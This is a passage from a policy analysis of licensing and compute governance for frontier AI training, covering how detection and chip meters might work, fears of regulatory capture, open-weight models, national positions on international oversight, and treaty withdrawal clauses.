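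Satellites can help enforce a treaty that forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, because a site small enough to escape them would need most of a year or longer to finish such a run. They are little help if the limit is 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 chips would reach in a month. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

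Reporting requirements can identify smaller data centres than satellites can. EU rules require the owners of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, and a site of that size could hold about 500 H100s. The rules are meant for environmental purposes, and someone running a secret project would not report it, but honest reports would leave inspectors with fewer sites to investigate.

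Staff on secret projects may also report them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Scher (2026), recommends rewards for whistleblowers. He points to the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers can expose projects of any size, but small projects have fewer people who might report them. Scher also cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on fewer than eight H100s. The research that makes large data centres less necessary is therefore often too small to detect.

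### Licences built into chips

Engineers could also build the licence check into the chip, as in Aguirre's expiring licence, so that enforcement would not depend on the owner's honesty. A meter would count the chip's operations against an allowance that only a licence digitally signed by the authority could renew. For a chip running at 4×10^14 FLOP/s, a ten-day allowance would be about 3.5×10^20 FLOP.

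*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews 20 hardware controls and describes three ways to build the meter. One design spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each able to block the chip's work. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they would have no protective casing. Another design routes all data through a separate processor in a tamper-proof case. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published its effect on the chip's speed. The cheapest option adapts counters that chips already have, but these are designed for finding faults, and a hostile owner could probably interfere with them.

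A meter counts operations whatever their purpose, so answering customers' questions would use up the allowance just as training does. The authority would still need another way to distinguish the two.

The controls that a treaty would need most are the least developed of the 20. Cloud billing records are available now, but chip meters would need 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough chips had them. If work began in early 2027, meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. If training efficiency tripled every year until then, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.4×10^23 FLOP by the earlier date and 1.5×10^22 by the later one. Meters could still help at that level because they would work on small groups of new chips as well as large ones, but they would not cover the millions of older chips without them.

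### The argument of *The Closing Window*

Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher, argues that governments should prepare for this problem now, even if they do not want to restrict AI yet, because if they later want to, they may have lost the ability. Chips could spread to too many places to track. Developers could learn to train large models across many small sites, or need much less compute. A company could release a dangerous model, or countries could refuse inspections. Some of these changes would be almost impossible to reverse, and nobody knows how to tell in advance when it will be too late to act.

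Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The developer also makes many copies during training and cannot reliably prove that it has deleted them all. Controls at data centres therefore work well for preventing a model from being trained but poorly for containing it afterwards, which favours requiring a licence before training rather than only before release.

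Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. New chips would work only if their location could be verified. Governments would control exports of chipmaking equipment to keep chip production in a few places. They would also share information about large data centres with rival governments.

He considers the present downsides of these measures relatively small but does not quantify them. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers would have to trust a cloud company, and large cloud companies would gain customers. Export controls could also defeat their purpose, since a country that cannot buy chips or the machines to make them has more reason to develop its own. China is already building its own chip supply, and if it succeeds, inspectors will have more factories to watch.

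Barnett acknowledges that comprehensive monitoring matters less to governments that would rely on liability or company reports. His case for it is stronger for governments that want licences, because slowing or redirecting AI development requires much the same monitoring as stopping it.

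## Does licensing protect the leading companies and countries?

An authority that can refuse a training run can also keep a competitor out of the market, even unintentionally. Critics of licensing often combine three claims: that it adds costs which large firms bear more easily, that leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and that an international licence would preserve the current ranking of states. These claims need separate evidence, because a licence could be cheap even if OpenAI wrote the rules behind it, and an agency free of company influence could set requirements that a new laboratory can't afford.

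### Who has supported and opposed licensing

In May 2023, Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency that would spare smaller companies and open-source developers. Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, backed licences for highly capable models and their data centres later that month. Google preferred to rely on existing regulators. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of lobbying for rules that would protect their companies from open-source competitors.

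Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025 leading AI companies had moved from asking for regulation to promoting policies for growth and for beating China. Two months later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

OpenAI changed direction again after the attack on Hugging Face. On 9 September, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wanted independent assessments and shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but did not ask for a licence by name. The rules would apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", not to startups and small developers far from the frontier. It is unclear whether they would cover a small company whose model matched the leaders'. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls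 For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously lobbied against.

Anthropic's proposal of 30 November comes closer to a licence. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that it would allow a model's training or deployment to be blocked if the model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside his own company. They may do better after January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, as Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) notes.

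OpenAI was already a market leader when it argued against pre-approval in 2025. If a licence were an obvious way to protect its position, it would probably have kept asking for one. Its stance seems instead to have followed the political mood, although it could still profit from a licence it supported for other reasons.

### Costs that large firms bear more easily

Some of the costs of a licence are fixed. A developer has to write a safety case, hire security staff and answer the reviewers' questions whether its run costs $10 million or $1 billion. Other costs, such as monitoring and idle chips, grow with the run. As a share of the cost of the run:

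burden = F/R + v

F is the fixed cost, R is the cost of the run, and v is the share of R spent on costs that grow with R. Only F/R puts small developers at a disadvantage. The table assumes that F is $10 million, an invented figure that would pay for about 30 specialists and some outside tests, and that 10^24 FLOP costs roughly $1 million.

| Threshold | Cost of a run at this size | Fixed cost as a share of the run | Developers that have trained above it |
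|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | 1,000% | Perhaps dozens |
| 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | 100% | About a dozen by mid-2025, probably more now |
| 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | 10% | Probably fewer than ten |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1 billion | 1% | Very few, if any |

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Requiring a licence at 10^24 FLOP could drive many small developers out of the business, while a threshold of 10^26 would mainly burden the leading companies rather than their smaller rivals. A cost of $10 million would be about 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2025.

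A high threshold doesn't help a company that is about to reach the frontier, where competition with the leaders matters most. The new laboratory in the earlier example, with its budget of $700 million, could afford a fixed cost of $10 million, but delay would hurt it more. A two-week pause on 50,000 chips costs about $34 million, or 16% of the computing cost of an 87-day run. Google could move its chips to another project during the pause, but a company with only one project would have to leave them idle.

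Economists have measured how approval rules affect competition in other industries. In 1962, after the thalidomide case, the US Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year fell by more than half after the law passed. Critics replied that the decline had started earlier and had also occurred in other countries. In 1990 Lacy Glenn Thomas found that research productivity had collapsed at small firms, while large firms lost less and gained sales because they had fewer competitors.

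The evidence from banking is more reassuring. Founders opened more than 100 new US banks a year from 1990 to 2008, but fewer than two a year from 2009 to 2013. Many bankers blamed the rules that followed the financial crisis. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich of the Federal Reserve estimated in 2016 that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened without the new rules, because the economy was weak and interest rates were low. Banks needed a charter throughout this period, so the study measures the effect of making licensing stricter, not of introducing licensing.

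Neither result transfers directly to AI. Even small companies need approval for every new drug, and clinical trials are among the largest costs of developing a drug. In frontier AI, chips currently cost far more than safety tests, and a threshold can exempt most developers. Thomas's finding would become more relevant if an authority required many months of testing for each model or lowered the threshold enough to cover small companies.

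The AI market can also become more concentrated without licensing. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, described competition among developers of language models as "pretty ferocious" in August. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he worried more about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Wheeler warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals if the AI boom collapses. A fair assessment of licensing would compare it with this market, where entry is already limited.

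### Rules shaped by the leading companies

Regulators depend on the companies they supervise, because those companies have the models, the data and many of the experts. A company can use this position to get rules that are easy for it to follow or hard for its rivals.

In September, Ferguson said that AI companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name a company. Amodei had just asked the government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind such a waiver.

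Ferguson has also warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for a regulatory "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He favours enforcing existing laws, and his agency, the FTC, is investigating several leading AI companies. A year earlier, in a September 2025 speech, the FTC (2025) feared that hasty AI regulation would entrench a different set of incumbents, the Big Tech companies, and hoped that AI would give them their first real competition in decades. By that account, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the challengers.

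The best-documented attempts to shape the rules in 2026 would have weakened them. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had written. The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic then promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

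OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law has similar problems. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the blueprint does not define its term "severe risk", and that a government centre would develop the missing test methods with the firms it measures. Hassabis has proposed an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea.

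A rule that tolerates up to 50 deaths does not keep a small rival out of the market, so these examples do little to support Ferguson's warning, though they do support the broader claim that companies will try to write rules they can accept. The informal approvals of summer 2026 may have favoured incumbents more. As Dean Ball complained in *What Should Be Done*, nobody knew the requirements, so each release had to be negotiated. A new company without contacts in Washington would probably have found that harder than OpenAI did.

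Supporters of regulation can reply that companies have more influence without a law than with one. Lehane argues that frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules, and that public standards and independent checks would reduce this power. A financial motive also does not make a safety argument wrong. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called many of the safety views "very genuinely held". He added that OpenAI and Anthropic were commercially vulnerable because they "don't have huge moats". If he is right on both points, the companies have both sincere and selfish reasons to want rules, and legislators have to judge each rule by its effects.

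### Open-weight developers

Licensing creates a problem for open-weight models that exempting small companies would not solve. Leicht explains in *Locked Down* that US officials accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 because classifiers, programs that screen requests, would stop it from answering dangerous ones. People who download a model can train such safeguards out of it. An authority that applied the same standard to open and closed models could therefore approve a closed model and refuse an open one with identical abilities. It also could not take back a mistaken approval of an open model.

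Closed developers would profit from these refusals even if every one were justified. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open models do not need a large market share to limit what closed companies can charge. Mozilla, which promotes open software, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the best open models are about four months behind the closed ones. It also estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The estimates use METR's data, which are unreliable for the newest models, but they give an idea of how much competition a strict licence could remove.

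On 24 July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign, according to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*.

Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out that Nvidia sells the chips people need to run a downloaded model. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving models away, and doing so hurts rivals that charge for theirs. Meta now has a closed frontier model too, Muse Wonder, which it released in October, three days before publishing the weights of the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open.

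American policy has so far favoured developers of open-weight models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models reportedly covers only the most powerful closed systems. This avoids protecting the closed companies, but it exempts open-weight releases, which are the hardest to undo.

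One compromise would let a developer publish a model's weights once closed models with the same abilities had been available for a set time, such as six months. Defenders could use the closed models to find and fix software flaws before attackers had an unrestricted version. The open developer would lose some sales but could stay in business. The delay would not be enough for a model that could help design a biological weapon, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine for every possible germ in six months.

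### Closing the door on other countries

Licensing can preserve the current ranking of countries if those that already have powerful models may keep them while latecomers need permission to build their own. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could keep using their existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but Brazil could not train one. The limit would also rule out projects like Switzerland's Apertus, a national model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers. Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3×10^24 FLOP.

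This resembles a long-standing complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the model for Belfield's chip agreement. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate towards disarmament, though all five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century later. India considered the treaty discriminatory, never joined, and built its own weapons.

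Some American supporters of AI rules openly want to preserve their country's lead. Amodei has asked Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad. According to InfoCom, he argues that the US lead would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully. OpenAI reportedly also supports tighter limits on China's access to chips. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented American laws as the groundwork for a "US-led global framework".

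A policy that protects a company's lead may well give the company time to be careful, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to see an international licence as another way to hold their country back. China's government already objected in 2023 to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development.

The comparison with the NPT is weaker if any country can meet the conditions for a licence. The NPT recognises only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so no other country can now qualify. Under a licensing system, a Brazilian company could submit the same kind of safety evidence as OpenAI and receive the same licence. The leading companies would also have to apply most often, because they train the largest models. The comparison is much closer for an agreement that combines a low ceiling with an exemption for existing models.

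Latecomers may also gain from restraint. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and the NPT is probably one reason the number is so low. A country that gave up the bomb was therefore less likely to face a neighbour that had one. Countries could lose more by giving up frontier AI, however, because the same models may also be valuable for medicine, science and business.

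### Testing the remedies

Some proposed remedies reduce one of these problems but make another worse. A high threshold or the $1 billion spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would spare small developers the costs, but neither would change who writes the rules. Lowering a compute threshold to keep up with more efficient training would also extend licensing to smaller companies.

Regulators can charge smaller companies less. The US Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug, but it can waive the fee for the first application from a company with fewer than 500 employees. An AI authority could charge in proportion to the compute each run uses. If it needed $100 million a year and expected to license runs totalling 2×10^27 FLOP, it could charge $5 million for every 10^26 FLOP. At the compute price given earlier, each developer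 would pay about 5% of the cost of its run. However, the largest companies would then provide most of the authority's income, which might make it reluctant to refuse them licences. Governments could avoid this by collecting the fees themselves and setting the authority's budget separately.

Independent review is one way to address company influence. Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outside testers to conduct mandatory tests, and OpenAI supports a California bill that would require auditors to register and be independent. Reviewers' independence depends largely on who chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that pollution was within the legal limit than auditors hired by the factories,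 and the factories they audited then polluted less. Far fewer people are qualified to evaluate AI, so an authority might have to train more evaluators before it could assign them at random.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want the regulator to encourage competition as well as enforce safety rules. Such a regulator might notice a requirement that excludes rivals without making anyone safer. The two aims will sometimes conflict, as with open-weight models, so legislators would have to decide which comes first.

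Shared access to compute would help universities and countries that cannot afford their own. But Apertus used only about a fifteenth of the compute in the 9.6×10^25 FLOP example. A training run the size of that example would cost a government around $100 million in computing alone, and the government would have to repeat it every year or so to match the leaders. Access to foreign models is cheaper, but it can end suddenly, as the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed. A treaty could promise notice before a cut-off or let member countries hold copies of the weights, though extra copies would increase the risk of theft.

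Expiry dates could make early advantages temporary. If approvals for existing models lapsed after two years, their owners would have to meet the same standard as newcomers. Repeated applications would burden small companies, so the authority could simplify renewal for models that had not changed and had caused no serious incidents.

The treaty itself could also expire. The NPT required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so the countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse. An AI treaty could instead end after ten years unless most countries without frontier developers voted to renew it. Those countries could refuse if the leaders had not provided the promised access. However, developers might stockpile chips and prepare large runs as the date approached, in case the vote failed.

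## Why states refuse an international veto

A government might accept all of these remedies and still refuse to let foreigners decide whether its companies may train a model. It may fear losing a military or economic lead, doubt that rivals would comply, want to protect secrets, lack the legal power to hand over the decision, or not believe that the danger is serious. A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. For example, inspections reassure a government that expects cheating but alarm one that worries about secrets.

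### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal for stronger oversight. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
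2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing arrangements and explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

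The 22 leaders and ministers who signed at launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. The other 19 countries were Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, as Hindustan Times noted, and neither did Japan or India, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

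The signatories did not agree to an international veto. The third request would let an institution call governments to a meeting about a dangerous model, but does not give it the power to stop the model. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews. That agency inspects nuclear facilities but does not license them.

For the same reason, a country's absence does not prove that it rejects oversight. Seven weeks later, France launched its own text, the Paris call for AI safety, which supports independent evaluations, common rules for reporting incidents, and ways to shut models down. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists six countries that signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also signed. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent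 took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

Britain and Japan also took part without signing. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants to pursue international standards through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

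EU governments could argue that they do not need a world regulator because the AI Act already lets the Commission restrict or recall a model sold in Europe. This argument is reasonable for models sold there, but the Act gives the Commission little power over a foreign laboratory that sells nothing in Europe.

### The American and Chinese positions

The United States has rejected international control most openly. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

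In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel only writes reports, but the US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called it a "significant overreach" and said her country would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence (AP, 2026). According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), she raised the objection "with sovereignty in mind" and described AI as a technology that would determine economic and strategic competition this century.

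Trump repeated the position to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day after the launch of the Call for Control. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he said the United States led China "by a lot" and that whoever wins the competition in superintelligence, his preferred name for AI, "wins". The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States, as the leader, saw no reason to constrain AI with new global structures. He also encouraged each country to regulate for itself, according to Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026).

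These statements show that fear of losing the lead is a real reason. But that fear alone does not explain American policy, because officials were willing to impose some commercial loss on American companies when they made the decision themselves. They interrupted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June and delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6. Both restrictions were short and neither stopped a training run, so they are weak evidence of how Washington would treat a longer limit, even one of its own.

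China speaks more favourably of international rules. Its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that in October China published its "Xiong'an Vision", which favours regulation centred on the UN and more cooperation on open-source AI for developing countries.

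At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused unnamed major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony" (CNews, *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026).

China also insists on sovereignty. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it asked countries to respect one another's sovereignty and to obey local laws when they supply AI abroad. When the UN created its panel and dialogue in 2025, a group of developing countries that negotiates jointly with China named sovereignty, equity and transparency as principles, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. China can therefore support UN rules and still refuse to let a foreign inspector approve a Chinese training run. A UN body would also suit China better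 than one run from Washington, because China has a veto on the Security Council and many friends in the General Assembly.

### Would a rival comply?

Even if both governments wanted restraint, each might expect the other to cheat, and there is precedent. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

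In the earlier example of a race between the two countries, racing was better for Washington whatever China did, provided that winning alone was valuable enough. Here both countries are in that position. In each cell, the first number is what the outcome is worth to the United States and the second what it is worth to China:

| | China restrains its developers | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States restrains its developers | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
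| The United States races | 9, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries therefore race and end up with 2, although each would prefer 6. Trust does not solve this, because a government would still gain by cheating even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

Verification can change the result. Let q be the chance that the rival discovers a secret training run early enough to respond by racing too, which leaves both countries with 2. A cheater can then expect:

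9 × (1 − q) + 2 × q

Keeping to the agreement is worth 6, which is more than this if q is above 3/7, or about 43%. The required figure rises with the value of winning alone:

| Value of winning alone | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 9 | 43% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 100 | 96% |

Small data centres are hard to find, so an agreement with a low compute threshold might not reach even the first of these figures. Inspectors also have to find the run before the developer finishes the model, because after that the cheater may already have its payoff of 9.

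False alarms are also a problem. If inspectors have a 10% chance each year of wrongly accusing an honest country, that country has only a 35% chance of going ten years without a false accusation. The two governments would need a way to check an accusation before responding to it.

Some governments would refuse an international veto even if verification were perfect. Suppose Washington expects to win an open race and values that outcome at 7 instead of 2. It would then prefer racing openly to mutual restraint, which it values at 6. Trump's statements at the UN suggest that he sees the race roughly this way. Lovelace and Kratsios objected mainly to who would hold the authority, which inspections would not change.

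### Secrets and the dispute over British access

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models to find out what they can do and how people could misuse them. The Telegraph reported that in 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the institute before release. On 11 October the newspaper reported that the administration had reversed this decision, so developers could again offer early access. Trump's spokespeople and the two companies did not immediately comment.

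Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and its institute has no power to refuse a model. If Washington hesitated to let British testers see unreleased models, it would be much less likely to let Chinese inspectors read training code, as the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would require. The reversal suggests, however, that access is negotiable. It is also unclear from the Telegraph's report why officials made the request. They may have wanted to protect secrets, to see the models first, or to keep control of a bargaining tool.

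Inspectors can measure the size of a training run without reading any code, but to judge a new training method they have to know how it works. Fear of exposing secrets is therefore a better argument against case-by-case approval than against inspections that check the size of training runs.

Chemical weapons inspectors already work with partial access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers at a site during a special inspection, provided it shows its compliance another way. This would be harder at an AI data centre, where inspectors would need to check the computers themselves.

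### What the US Constitution allows

US law supports part of Kratsios's political argument to the Security Council that Americans' own representatives would regulate on their behalf. The president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, or 67 if all 100 attend. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning nuclear tests. The Democratic majority that takes over the Senate in January 2027 could not approve a treaty without Republican votes.

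Even a ratified treaty might not give an international body any power over an American company. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts without a law from Congress, and that the president could not make it binding alone. An international body's refusal to approve a training run or model would probably need a similar law to bind an American company.

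Congress could make it illegal to train a frontier model without an international body's approval, but a company could challenge that law under the Constitution. Officials who exercise significant authority under American law must be appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department. Foreign inspectors who could block an American training run would not be appointed this way. The courts have not decided a similar case, so it is uncertain how they would rule.

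Licences for open-weight models raise a separate question about free speech, whoever issues them. In 1999 a US federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code, because doing so restrained speech in advance. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide. It is also unclear whether a file of model parameters would count as speech.

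These limits are a strong objection to a foreign veto over American companies, but a much weaker one to national licences issued under international rules. A US regulator could refuse a training run for failing a standard that American negotiators had helped to write. Congress made a similar compromise on chemical inspections in a 1998 law. International inspectors can enter American plants, with a warrant if the owner objects, but the president can refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

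Legal limits explain less about why the other large powers refuse a veto. China's government is unlikely to lose a legal challenge to a veto in its own courts. EU members have already accepted EU-level decisions on banks and medicines, so their constitutions do not altogether forbid handing such decisions to an outside body.

### Do governments believe in the danger?

At the UN, Trump ridiculed warnings that AI could "kill us all", but his government has treated frontier models as dangerous when the threat was a cyberattack. A security concern prompted the June directive, and in October his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. At a G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger, but described their response as "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S.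 to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

How much a government needs other countries depends partly on which danger it fears. If the US government fears that criminals will misuse American models, it can restrict access at home and help companies fix their software. But restraint at home is not enough if it fears that a developer in any country could lose control of a far more capable system. American officials seem to accept the danger of misuse more readily than the danger of losing control, which helps explain why they act alone.

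Other governments now talk about AI far more than they did. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named "runaway" AI as one of three existential threats. But many speakers were concerned about access to the technology, and mentioning AI is poor evidence that a government would accept limits on it. A UN advisory body had earlier found that 118 of the 193 member states took no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives, so some of them may want a say in the rules more than they want stricter ones.

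### The right to leave an agreement

A government may find a limit easier to accept if it can withdraw when its view of the risks changes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers when a cap on training compute should rise or end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some countries with weaker AI industries have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. The great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

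Finke thinks a good condition for raising the cap would, in order of importance, track the real risk, preserve sovereignty, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. He surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specified conditions that would end the whole treaty, and most dealt only with what happens when one country wants to leave.

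Finke compared several options for ending or leaving a treaty. Under international law, a country can generally leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if all parties consent, unless they meant to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies it. An unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, and Finke thinks this might cover an outside country gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could prepare for it. A council of experts might track the risk more closely, but governments could disagree with it about which risks matter most and see its power as a loss of sovereignty.

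Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint. The signatories would set up a new organisation at the start, and at the end of the period it would specify when development could safely continue. Meanwhile, a country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took around that long to build, so a signatory could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building one. This notice period is fairly short, since about 72% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites require longer.

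His proposal addresses the fear of falling behind, but it makes the agreement less stable. If one great power gives notice, the others can spend the same four months preparing to race. On the earlier figures, an 87-day pre-training run that began when the notice period ended could finish less than seven months after the announcement. A longer notice period would give diplomats more time, but a government that feared an outsider might ignore it.

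Withdrawal clauses make leaving a treaty more orderly, but they have not prevented disputes and cannot prevent a powerful country from leaving. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and other countries still disagree about whether it was valid. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice, despite Russian objections.

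### What persuaded governments to accept limits before

Supporters of an AI agreement can reply that governments have accepted intrusive limits on technologies they considered vital. For decades, Soviet leaders treated inspections on their territory as a cover for spying. But under a 1987 treaty banning a class of nuclear missiles, they let American inspectors live beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah.

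The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 helped to produce a partial ban on nuclear tests. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. The following year, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Finke argues that strong beliefs about nuclear danger also led governments to accept international inspectors in their civilian nuclear plants. He assumes that governments negotiating an AI agreement would take the risks of AI as seriously, but Trump has not done so publicly.

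New leadership also mattered, because Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the inspections that his predecessors had refused. Once he did, American officials retreated from their own demand to inspect any site at any time, because they too were concerned about secrets and did not want Soviet inspectors in sensitive American facilities.

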